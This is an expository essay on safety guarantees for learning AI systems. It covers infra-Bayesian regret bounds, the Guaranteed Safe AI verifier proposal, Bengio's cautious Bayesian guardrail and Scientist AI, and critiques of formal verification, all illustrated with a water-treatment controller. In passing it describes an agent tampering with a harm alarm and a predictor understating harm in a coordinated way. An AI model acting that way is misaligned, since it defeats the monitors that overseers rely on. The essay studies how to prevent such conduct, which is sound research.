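In the earlier example of three responses to falling chlorine, suppose the best response scores 100 in either river. If the partial model allows any probability of a spill, the worst expected scores are 5 for adding chlorine, 99 for testing a sample and 95 for shutting the intake, so the agent tests. If the model allows only probabilities up to 1 per cent, the worst expected score for adding chlorine is 99.05, so the agent adds chlorine. The agent switches to testing when the highest probability allowed exceeds 1 in 95, the same threshold as for the Bayesian agent. The designer can specify a range instead of a single probability, but a range that is too narrow makes the agent as reckless as an overconfident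 prior would.

Choosing by the worst case can also make an agent abandon a good plan halfway through. Suppose there are two possible rivers, and in both an alarm rings half the time. If the alarm stays quiet, the agent earns 1 in the first river and 0 in the second. If it rings, the agent must choose between action A, which earns 0.2 in the first river and 0.8 in the second, and action B, which earns 0.5 in both. Before the alarm, the worst-case expected reward is 0.4 for the plan to take A and 0.25 for the plan to take B, so the agent plans to take A. Once the alarm rings, an agent that considers only what can still happen compares A's worst case of 0.2 with B's 0.5 and switches to B.

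Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by attaching an offset to each distribution. The offset is the expected reward from the cases that did not occur, which here is 0.5 for the first river and 0 for the second. The rewards after the alarm count for half, and adding the offsets to them gives 0.4 for A and 0.25 for B again, so the agent keeps to its plan. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) notes that this offset distinguishes the theory from a direct application of credal sets.

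### Why an agent smaller than its world needs partial models

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, propose partial models for agents that are too small to hold an exact description of their surroundings. One of their examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the movement of its arm fairly well, but not the behaviour of the people in the house, who may respond to what the robot did last week. A set of distributions can cover the people's behaviour without making the robot's model of its arm less precise.

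Partial models can also cover other learners, which cause the "grain of truth" problem. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) points out that a method that does well against every strategy in a class may not belong to that class.

There are other ways to get a guarantee without a true hypothesis. One is to compete with the best rule on a fixed list, as the forecaster does. But if an agent sees only the result of its own action, its regret grows with √N for N rules, rather than with √(ln N). Kosoy and Pathak call this hopeless for a large class. Another way is to add to the regret bound an error term that depends on how far the closest hypothesis is from the truth. Appel and Kosoy object that this usually requires a hypothesis that is nearly right in every situation, whereas realistic approximations fail outside some region. A partial model can be exact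 inside that region and leave everything outside it unspecified.

### Zeros in the even places

Suppose an agent guesses the digits of a binary sequence one at a time and scores 1 for each correct guess. Every even position holds a 0. The odd positions can hold anything, including digits that an opponent picks knowing the agent's method but unable to predict its random choices. The agent's only hypothesis is the partial model that the even positions hold 0.

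The agent guesses 0 in the even places and is always right there. In an odd place, if it guesses 0 with probability q, it is right with probability q when the digit is 0 and 1 − q when the digit is 1. The smaller of these is largest when q is one half, so the agent tosses a coin. Its guaranteed average score is

(1 + 1/2) / 2 = 3/4

No method can guarantee more, because the odd digits might themselves come from a fair coin.

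Suppose a Bayesian learner has two complete hypotheses. Under the first, every even place holds 0 and each odd place holds 1 with probability 0.99. Under the second, every place holds 1 with probability 0.8. The sequence is actually all zeros, so both hypotheses are false. Each pair of zeros has probability 0.01 under the first hypothesis and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 under the second, so the odds in favour of the second quadruple with every pair. The learner soon guesses 1 every time, which is always wrong. It loses the correct rule for the even places because the hypothesis containing that rule also makes a bad guess about the odd ones.

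The designer could fix this learner by adding a hypothesis under which the odd digits are fair coin tosses. That hypothesis is also false, but here it would lead to good guesses. The forecaster would also get close to 3/4 if its list included the rule "guess 0 in even places and toss a coin in odd ones". So partial models are not necessary for a task this simple. They matter more when the agent sees only the results of its own actions, or when it is hard to find a false but harmless way to fill the gaps. The standard theorems assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is true, so they give no guarantee for a learner whose complete hypotheses are all false.

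### What the agent eventually secures

Appel and Kosoy define the regret of a policy π against a partial model M over T rounds as

Reg_T(π, M) = max over θ consistent with M of [ T · max over a of f_M(a) − E(total reward in θ) ]

An environment θ is consistent with M if, whatever has happened before, the distribution of outcomes after the agent takes an action a lies in M(a). Within these limits the environment can change over time or react to the agent. If the regret grows more slowly than T for every M in the class, the agent's average reward eventually gets close to the reward that any true partial model guarantees. If several models are true, the agent must do about as well as the highest of their guarantees. For example, if the odd digits are all 1 and the class includes a model with this constraint, an average reward of 3/4 is no longer enough.

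This standard is lower than the best fixed choice in hindsight, a common benchmark for learners that face an adversary. Appel and Kosoy chose it because, for some problems of this kind, regret measured in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. The model "anything can happen" is always true, but it guarantees only the worst possible reward. The guarantee therefore still depends on the assumption that some true partial model in the class ensures an acceptable reward, which is weaker than assuming that the class contains a complete and true description of the world.

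Appel and Kosoy's algorithm learns which models are true by running an imaginary prediction market. Each partial model is a bettor that bets against the market's forecast when the forecast falls outside its set. The algorithm sets the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor with a true model would profit whenever the forecast was outside its set, but it can never own more than the total wealth, so the forecast can be far from that set in only a limited number of rounds. For N models, the squared errors of the forecast add up to at most ln(2N/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. If the largest possible error in a round is 1, this bound is about 700 for 2^1000 models and δ = 0.001, however long the run. Bayesian updating has a similar bound when one of its complete hypotheses is true, so in this respect partial models are hardly any harder to learn.

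A forecast can agree with a partial model and still be too optimistic. Suppose the model is that some action always earns at least 0.7, and the action actually earns 0.8. A market that always forecasts 0.9 never contradicts the model, but it always overestimates the reward. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever the forecast reward is too high. A second algorithm uses the forecasts to pick actions that either earn nearly as much as the plausible models guarantee or help distinguish between those models.

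### Rates and computing time

Appel and Kosoy apply their method to two settings. The first is a bandit problem, in which an agent picks one option per round and sees only that option's outcome. Each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the outcome probabilities. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound on regret grows as √T, where T is the number of rounds, and in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis space. Kosoy's earlier bound for this setting grew with the square of that dimension.

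In the second setting, the agent acts in T episodes of H steps each, with S possible states and A actions, and a set of distributions governs each change of state. The regret is at most of order H√(S³AT), again apart from logarithmic factors, whereas the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Suppose the plant's controller treats each day as an episode of 144 decisions. It chooses among ten doses, and each of its four readings has three levels, which gives 81 states. If the constant and the logarithms are set to 1, the bound is vacuous for the first 300 million years.

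Neither result comes with an efficient algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak found the first efficient algorithm for a case of the bandit problem in which the set of options and the set of possible outcomes are both balls, the higher-dimensional version of a disc. An option might be a pair of doses and an outcome a pair of readings. A hypothesis specifies some linear relation between the doses and the average readings, for instance that the remaining chlorine rises by 0.6 for each unit added, and does not specify anything else.

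Their simpler algorithm keeps a region of plausible combinations of options and average outcomes, which starts out small. It works in blocks of n rounds:

1. If some option has no plausible outcome yet, the learner chooses it. Otherwise it chooses the option with the best worst case among its plausible outcomes.
2. It plays that option n times and averages the outcomes, which leaves an error of about 1/√n.
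3. If the average falls outside the region, it enlarges the region to include it.

The learner enlarges the region only about ln n times, and each block in which it does so adds at most about n to its regret. The other blocks add about 1/√n per round. The total is about n ln n + T/√n. Ignoring logarithms, this is smallest when n is about T^(2/3), which makes the regret about T^(2/3) as well. Kosoy and Pathak improved this to √T by ending a block as soon as its outcomes stray far enough from the region. No learner can do better than √T in this setting, except for logarithmic factors. For the plant's 316,000 decisions, the improvement lowers the regret from about 4,600 to about 560, ignoring constants. Kosoy and Pathak report that they proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly by themselves and that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found the √T bound when they gave it their notes.

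Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (the shape made by all probability distributions over a finite list), if the options form a general polytope (a solid with flat faces), or if the constraints are slightly more complicated. In these cases, finding the best option is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where finding the best option for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard.

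| Result | Setting | Regret, apart from logarithms | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and Kosoy | Bandit with linear constraints | √T | No efficient algorithm given |
| Appel and Kosoy | Episodes with finitely many states | H√(S³AT) | No efficient algorithm given |
| Kosoy and Pathak | Bandit in which options and outcomes form balls | √T | Polynomial time |
| Kosoy and Pathak | The same, but outcomes form a simplex | No efficient learner expected | NP-hard |

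### When the guarantee is true but useless

Partial models do not remove the problem of traps. In the bandit setting, a true model must hold in every round, including those after a disaster. Suppose a high dose of coagulant can ruin the filters, after which every dose leads to bad water. Every true model must then allow bad water after every dose, so none guarantees more than a very low reward. An agent that has ruined the filters can therefore still satisfy the regret bound. The results for episodes avoid this problem only because each episode starts afresh, and a plant with ruined filters cannot start afresh.

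The two-button example is similar. If a single partial model includes both worlds, the agent can guarantee an expected reward of one half per step by pressing a button at random. It has no regret against this model, because one half is the most it can guarantee. The partial model makes the problem learnable by lowering the standard against which regret is measured, and the agent still goes to Hell half the time.

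Worst-case reasoning also does not make the learner cautious about actions it has never tried. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm starts with few plausible outcomes, so it tends to overestimate what an untried action guarantees, and it tries the action to find out. It is pessimistic about what could happen under a given description of the world but optimistic about which description is true. This is an efficient way to learn when mistakes do little harm, but it would be a bad way to learn about filters.

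Even without traps, the agent may take a very long time to secure the reward. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of a terminal that gives reward only after the agent enters a password of n binary digits, and resets after a wrong attempt. The password takes only n bits to describe, and an agent that knows it can enter it in n steps. But finding it may take about 2^n attempts, or a trillion for 40 digits. Infra-Bayesian learners face the same delay, because a complete hypothesis is a partial model with one distribution in each set.

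A designer also has to choose the class of partial models. The model of the storage tanks would help on the day of the spill only if the controller can form it and the tanks don't leak. A model that leaves more unspecified is more likely to be true but usually guarantees less reward. Infra-Bayesianism describes this trade-off exactly, but the designer still needs knowledge of rivers and tanks to choose well.

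### Demski and Shah on what makes networks generalize

In 2021, Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, debated whether infra-Bayesianism makes any interesting assumption about the world. The debate took place in the comments on *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, a post about alignment terminology. Demski agreed with Shah's criticisms of classical learning theory but hoped that newer work such as Kosoy's could overcome them.

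Shah's main complaint was about theories that try to explain why neural networks generalize. A network that does well on real images can also memorize random labels, so an explanation has to include some fact about the real data or the process that produced them. Shah thought theorists seemed reluctant to state such a fact, and he didn't see one in infra-Bayesianism.

Demski conceded that the theory is not a search for the particular regularity that networks exploit, but argued that it addresses the closely related question of which regularities we can realistically assume. It assumes that the world has useful partial descriptions, even if no complete description is small enough to use. Shah asked whether this was really an assumption, since it rules nothing out if every world has some partial description. He did not think the theorems required the description to be useful.

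Demski first replied with the example of a world that computes what an infra-Bayesian agent expects and then does the opposite. He admitted that this was not very illuminating and offered a better example, a universe where nobody could predict anything without modelling every particle. In our universe, simple low-level rules often lead to simple behaviour at larger scales, so a person can predict that a river will flood without following its molecules. A prior that only favours short programs for the whole universe gives no reason to expect such patterns. Demski wasn't sure that a universe without them was even logically possible, at least if it also contained computers. He added that the theorems do take usefulness into account, because they guarantee the agent a good reward only if some true partial model would secure one.

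This largely persuaded Shah. He restated the assumption as the claim that some partial model is good enough to give a non-vacuous regret bound, and he found it reasonable. He also said he would count an explanation of why networks succeed as progress, even if it did not lead to a system that could compete with them. He still thought current work was not making much progress on his question, but that infra-Bayesianism might plausibly help eventually.

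I think Shah was right to accept the assumption but want a fuller explanation. If useful partial models exist, that can explain why learning is possible with real images and impossible with random labels, where there is no pattern to find. It does not explain why ordinary training finds the pattern in the real images, when the same network could have memorized their labels too. Demski suggested that a large network acts as a mixture of many random sub-models, and that training removes the ones that fit the data badly, so the result resembles a Bayesian average. Shah thought it would be about as surprising for such a mixture to generalize as for any other program of a billion bits to do so. Appel, Kosoy and Pathak have since proved bounds for algorithms that work with explicit sets of distributions, but nobody has yet shown that a network trained by current methods satisfies any of these bounds.

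## Guarantees that hold relative to an explicit world model

Engineers who can't prove anything useful about a trained network can still check its outputs before anyone acts on them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) build a research agenda on this idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want the makers of a dangerous AI system to show quantitatively that it is safe enough, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better structural theory later brought this below 0.4 per cent.

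### A model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically what would happen if the AI system gave a particular output. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks the output, or the whole policy, against both and produces a certificate, which may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification. The certificate doesn't depend on how the AI system was trained or whether anyone understands how it works internally.

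Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would give if they worked. The three scales are separate, so a level 4 world model has no special connection with a level 4 verifier.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data carry the assumptions | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
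| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Random tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they agree with physical law | Logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for failures, guided by outputs |
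| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | The same search, guided by internal states too |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Tests that would cover every input if they ran for ever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 together |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite run has missed |
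| 9 | – | – | A proved limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They count only verifiers at level 8 and above as giving strong guarantees. Level 5 for the world model makes sense because some claims need no model. For example, a proof that the program never orders more than ten units of chlorine holds in any world, because it concerns only the program's outputs. Proving that the town's water is safe requires a description of the plant, since that is a claim about outcomes.

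Engineers can mix levels within one system. They might describe the pumps with tested physics and the townspeople with a set of possible behaviours without probabilities, much as in a partial model. The verifier then has to check every behaviour in the set.

### One decision at the plant

On the day of the spill, the chlorine level falls and the controller proposes adding two units. Suppose experts have audited a world model that includes failure probabilities for the valves and enough water in the storage tanks to supply the town for twelve hours. The model allows two explanations for the drop in chlorine, dirt or a chemical that treatment cannot remove, and doesn't assign a probability to either. The specification allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that the water leaving the plant will break a legal limit over the next twelve hours. The limits cover solvents as well as microbes.

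The verifier checks the dose under both explanations. The extra chlorine leads to a breach with a probability of, say, 1 in 50,000 if the cause is dirt, but a breach is almost certain if the cause is a chemical. The specification has to hold in both cases, so the verifier rejects the dose. The controller then proposes to shut the intake and use the tanks. A breach would now require a valve to fail, which has a probability of 1 in 20,000 under the model, and the verifier issues a certificate.

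The verifier would still have approved the chlorine dose, with a valid proof, if the experts had considered only dirt or the specification had mentioned only microbes. A verifier that only ran random tests might also have approved it, if those tests happened to cover only storms.

This model also does not distinguish a storm from a spill, so the plant would shut its intake in every storm, and a long storm would empty the tanks. If the operators installed a solvent sensor and added its error rate to the model, the verifier could approve chlorine in most storms.

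Dalrymple and colleagues suggest supplementing the model with a monitor that compares its predictions with events, and a trustworthy backup controller that takes over when the two disagree. A model that covered only dirt would predict that chlorine recovers within the hour. If chlorine stayed low, the backup could shut the intake, but the plant would already have taken in an hour of contaminated water.

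They also give a simple rule for a model that may be wrong. If it errs with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, the specification holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 1 in 100,000, this comes to 99.86 per cent for a day of 144 decisions and about 4 per cent for six years. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certificates that expire after a limited time, which makes each proof easier to find. But renewing the certificate every night does not raise the six-year figure unless somebody also corrects the model. The rule also requires a value for ε, which six years of logs without a spill cannot supply.

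### Refusing what a plausible hypothesis calls dangerous

When nobody can write the world model by hand, it has to be learned from data, which are usually consistent with several hypotheses. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study how to check whether an action is safe in that situation. Yoshua Bengio also co-authored the guaranteed-safety proposal.

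The paper describes a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is true, though nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the member with the true theory may be outvoted. If it instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member gives, its estimate can't be lower than the true probability. But one member with a badly wrong theory could then block every action, so the committee counts only the estimates of members whose theories fit the evidence well enough.

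To decide who gets a say, Bengio and colleagues borrow the test for leading models from the imitation algorithm of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, in which a smaller α lets in less likely hypotheses. Let w again be the prior weight of the true hypothesis. If α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ

P(harm | truth, data, action) ≤ max over leading i of P(harm | i, data, action)

at every time and for every action. A guardrail refuses any action for which the right-hand side exceeds a threshold C.

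The proof uses the fact that, if the true hypothesis generated the data, the reciprocal of its weight never rises on average. This reciprocal starts at 1/w, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/(δw) is at most δ. As long as it stays below 1/(δw), the true hypothesis has a weight above δw, and therefore above α, so it is one of the leading hypotheses. The maximum then includes the true probability of harm.

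The data don't have to be independent, so the agent's actions may affect them. But the set of hypotheses must be finite or countable, and it must include the true hypothesis with positive prior probability, which is the realizability assumption.

Suppose the controller assigns weights of 0.90 to a storm, 0.09 to a faulty sensor and 0.01 to a spill, and that adding chlorine causes harm with probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.95 under these three hypotheses. The weighted average is about 0.011, so a guardrail that uses the average with a threshold of 0.05 allows the dose. With α = 0.005, the spill is a leading hypothesis, so the maximum is 0.95 and the cautious guardrail blocks the dose. With α = 0.02, the spill is no longer a leading hypothesis, so the maximum falls to 0.01 and the cautious guardrail allows the dose.

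The safety of the method therefore depends on α, and choosing α correctly requires a lower bound on w. If it takes 100 bits to single out the truth and δ is 0.01, α must be below about 10^−32. Almost all hypotheses that the data haven't made extremely improbable will then count as leading, and at least one of them will usually predict a disaster.

Bengio and colleagues saw this happen in a simulation where a guardrail could reject an agent's actions. The agent chose among ten options with unknown average rewards, and if a reward exceeded a limit, a device exploded and the run ended. The simulation used 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, so a guarantee with δ = 0.05 would need α below 1 in 20,480. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected nearly every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values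 of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average over the hypotheses, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

Even a guardrail that used the true hypothesis often let the agent die when C was 0.1. If every action carries a 10 per cent risk of death, the agent has about a 93 per cent chance of dying within the 25 steps of a run.

The paper also proves a version for independent data from a fixed distribution, in which the guardrail uses only the hypothesis with the highest product of weight and probability of harm. This version needs no α, but it holds only after enough observations, and the theorem doesn't give the number required.

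A small α can help a guardrail prevent tampering. Suppose that under one hypothesis the alarm records harm when harm occurs, while under another harm is whatever the alarm records. Both predict the same data until somebody tampers with the alarm, so no evidence can separate them beforehand. A guardrail with a small α is cautious enough to keep both, so it can refuse the initial tampering attempt if tampering is harmful under the first hypothesis.

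### Scientist AI

Nobody can compute the weights exactly for hypotheses about the real world, so Bengio's 2025 Scientist AI proposal would train a neural network to approximate them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes Scientist AI as a non-agentic system (one that answers questions without pursuing goals) that could speed up safety research or act as a guardrail for any other AI agent.

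Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design in more detail and argue that such a network is unlikely to develop hidden goals. It takes a question and returns a probability that a statement about the world is true. The design puts two main requirements on its training:

- **Contextualization.** The training data must separate facts from claims. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's announcement that its product is safe enters the data as evidence that the company said so, and whether the product is safe stays an open question. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this keeps the predictor from imitating the self-preserving or deceptive people it reads about. LawZero is Bengio's research organization.
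- **Consequence-invariance.** Training must never reward a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. This rules out reinforcement learning on real outcomes, such as whether users liked the answer.

Separate code, which people can audit, decides what to do with the predictions. It withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much.

The main theorem is that, under assumptions about training, the process is unlikely to produce a predictor that is still dangerous with this guardrail in place. The argument is that a dangerous predictor must understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, that few predictors do this by chance, and that training does not favour those few. As with a vote among copies of one network, the argument weakens if a single flaw can cause all the errors, so the conclusion depends heavily on how errors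 cluster in real networks, which can be determined only by experiment.

The theorem also measures harm by the ideal Bayesian posterior given the training data, not by the true world. If that posterior assigns high probability to a storm when there has been a solvent spill, even a perfectly honest predictor will approve the chlorine. Bengio and colleagues say their argument covers neither this kind of mistake nor deliberate misuse. They state the requirements for contextualization but give no finished algorithm for it. LawZero calls the work a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them.

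Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that Bengio now believes the predictor can become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. Wiblin also reports that critics worry the method would be less sound in practice and may arrive too late to compete with ordinary systems.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the main written case against the wider proposal. Dickson also criticizes an earlier, bolder paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, and tends to treat that paper and the proposal as one. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the 2024 proposal, answers him point by point.

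Dickson doubts that anyone can model living things well enough. One of the proposal's examples is a machine that makes a DNA sequence only after a verifier confirms that the sequence's risk is below a limit. He argues that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating it in a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading group simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

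The response is that a partial model of biology can be true without being exact. To show that a virus cannot infect anyone, it suggests checking whether any pairing of a protein the virus codes for with a protein on the surface of human cells would let the virus in. The check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it requires modelling only a tiny patch of cell membrane, not a whole body. This is a good answer to the demand for a complete simulation, but the check can rule out harm only if there is no other route to it, and Dickson had already named one, inserting the sequence directly into a cell's DNA. According to the response, the full scheme is beyond current abilities. The 2024 paper also proposes a machine that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, which would be much easier to build but would protect only against those pathogens.

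People are harder to model than proteins. A set of possible behaviours wide enough to include what people actually do will often also include somebody doing harm with whatever the system provides. One response is to concede that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, or any problem that depends on what particular individuals do, and to recommend it for electrical grids, supply chains and similar settings that scientists understand well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply more boldly that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible. This is plausible, but a model inside a dangerous AI isn't yet one that people can read and audit.

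Harm is also hard to define. Dickson gives the example of a genuine photograph that misleads people when shown out of context. A commenter on his post describes a program whose ordinary requests trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. To specify that the program is harmless, one would have to describe everything it might break. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a measure that tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so once a system optimizes for it. For example, a controller that must keep chlorine high at one sensor might learn to release it next to the sensor.

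In response, engineers would list the states that a particular system must avoid, rather than try to define harm in general. A backup can make even this task easier. Suppose treated water spends two hours in a holding tank before it reaches the town, and a simple backup controller can close the outlet and flush the tank. The verifier then only has to show that, for the next two decisions, the learned controller will leave the plant in a state from which the backup can recover, not that every dose is right. This works well for a plant with a holding tank, but it doesn't help with the database server because nobody knows which states to list.

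Proving guarantees can also be hard. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, which makes an efficient general method very unlikely. Omohundro replies to a similar worry in the discussion of Dickson's post that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems and can design theirs to be easy to verify. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so an untrusted AI can search for the proof and a checker of a few hundred lines can confirm it.

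Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs, but he expects it to transform modelling and specification only once it is superintelligent, when it would be too late. According to the response, ordinary AI assistants can already draft models and find gaps in specifications for people to review. Progress in proving has been quick. The response cites a rise from 26 to 63 per cent in one year on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, and that figure is now old. There is less evidence about modelling, where a proof check doesn't catch wrong answers.

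Dickson's most basic objection is that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. Formal verification of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 showed that the program was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80 per cent. He also asks how a buyer could know that the machine in front of her is the one the proof describes.

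The response agrees that every guarantee is about a model. It points to monitors and backups to handle differences between the model and the world, and to cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular machine, though these also require trustworthy hardware. It rejects Dickson's claim that the proposal promises a failure rate of zero, and the 2024 paper supports this rejection because its definition allows limits on probability. More broadly, the response argues that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit.

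### Where such guarantees already work

Engineers have long verified controllers for narrow physical tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues cite hand-written world models for controllers in aircraft and self-driving cars, and proofs that a robot avoids collisions or that a drone stays within a safe region. In these cases, a few equations describe the motion and the specification is a region of space. The proofs don't cover everything around the machine, and as Dickson notes, no self-driving car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

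Software gives the clearest results, because its surroundings can be digital too. The response cites seL4, a small operating-system core that engineers have fully verified. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a neural network that learned to add numbers. An automated method converted the network into ordinary code, and the researchers proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. The speaker calls this a toy example, and addition also has an exact specification, unlike a goal such as "keep the town safe".

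Some useful models have no proof of their accuracy. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulator that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot was good enough to beat most human players, but nobody had proved a limit on the simulator's error.

The largest public test of the proposal is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple designed it and led it at first. Nora Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, that it set out in early 2024 to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields. The plan included a specialist team to develop the machine learning that the method would need, but ARIA dropped this part shortly before applications closed. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November, Dalrymple explained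 that he had expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the same abilities anyway, and had thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be chosen.

Ammann now directs the programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still lists energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials as possible applications, but the May 2026 thesis concentrates on cybersecurity and on tools for modelling and proof. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that everyday software and hardware are correct, including code on millions of Android devices. Success would be valuable because attackers exploit faults in such code. But the projects would mostly test the method where Dickson already expected it to work, and would provide little evidence about whether it works for rivers, bodies or crowds.

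### Where the assumption goes

The proposal removes the assumption about the world only for claims that hold in every possible world, such as a limit on the dose a program can order. For claims about outcomes, the assumption remains, but it is now written in a document that people can check for omissions, which they can't do with the controller's weights. Years before the tanker overturns, a chemist can read the plant's list of things that use up chlorine and ask why solvent isn't on it.

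How easily people can inspect the assumption depends on the kind of model. Anyone with the right training can inspect an audited causal model, while a black-box simulator's assumptions are about as hard to inspect as the controller's. Bengio's predictor falls somewhere between them. Its assumptions are encoded in a neural network, but an operator can query it for the probability of a spill and the effect a spill would have on the readings, then compare the answers with a chemist's.

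If neither the engineers nor the chemist has thought of a danger, it will be missing from the model even after an audit, and the proof will still succeed. The plant's safety then depends on its monitor detecting that events no longer fit the model while there is still time to close a valve.

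## The argument that better reasoning corrects a faulty world model

A monitor can show that events no longer fit a world model, but somebody still has to work out what is wrong with the model and what to put in its place. Some of those who doubt that guarantees are possible expect a capable AI system to do this itself. They can point to scientists, who began with badly mistaken ideas about heat, disease and the planets and replaced them without any proof in advance that they would succeed. Written out, the argument has four premises:

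1. When a system's world model is wrong in a way that matters, the model produces errors that the system can detect.
2. The system can respond by revising its concepts and methods, not only by shifting weight among the hypotheses it already has.
3. Its revisions are improvements more often than not.
4. It makes the correction before the faulty model leads it to do irreversible harm.

If all four hold, a system can reach a good enough model without disaster, even if all its initial hypotheses were false. None of them is true by logic alone, and the water plant example shows how each can fail.

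### Two kinds of solvent

Suppose the solvent from the tanker uses up chlorine. The controller attributes the drop in chlorine to a storm, adds two units, and predicts that the level will recover within the hour, but it stays low. If chlorine recovered on time after 190 of the 200 storms in the logs, the model gave a failure to recover a probability of about 5 per cent. The controller can detect that error, though it is a modest one. If it had called the operators after every such failure, it would have raised ten false alarms in six years, which is acceptable for keeping the water safe.

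Now suppose the tanker carried a solvent that doesn't react with chlorine. Flow, cloudiness, acidity and chlorine all stay where the model predicts, so the controller has no forecast error to reveal that the town is drinking solvent. The first sign may be patients arriving at the hospital. Better statistics would not help, because none of the controller's instruments measures the solvent.

A good reasoner might still find this fault without a failed prediction. Psychologists use the term "learning by thinking" for gaining knowledge without a new observation, through thought experiments, analogies or explaining something to oneself. This can happen because a person may know two facts for years without connecting them. If the controller has the information that tankers cross a bridge upstream, that they sometimes overturn, and that none of its instruments responds to solvent, it can infer that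 it would miss a spill and ask for another sensor.

This version of the argument is much better than one in which the system waits for errors. But it works only if the system looks for its own blind spots without prompting and already knows the relevant facts. A system that works out that a spill would go unnoticed still needs a sensor to detect one.

### Taylor on thinking and learning

In 2018 Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued against Kosoy that people avoid traps by "thinking, not just learning", citing ozone loss and nuclear war as examples. She granted that people can learn the principles of thinking, but held that those principles then generalize better than learning theory can prove.

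A chemist's knowledge of what reacts with chlorine, for example, comes from experiments that other people did elsewhere. She would be right to rely on that knowledge when working on a river, even though no statistical bound computed from the experiments covers the river, because it is not a random draw from the test tubes.

The ozone case supports Taylor more than Kosoy allowed when she objected that governments acted only after some damage was visible. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, before anyone had measured a loss. The United States banned most aerosol sprays that used them in 1978, and British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica only in 1985. But the hole surprised modellers, who had expected a slow, modest loss and had left reactions on the surface of polar ice clouds out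 of their models. Scientists found the danger early by reasoning, but they got its speed and location wrong and needed measurements to correct those errors.

Nuclear deterrence is weaker evidence because nobody can test the theory. By the 3/n rule, eighty years without a nuclear war only put an upper bound of about 4 per cent on the yearly probability of one, even assuming the years are independent. Good reasoning could explain that record, but so could a fair amount of luck.

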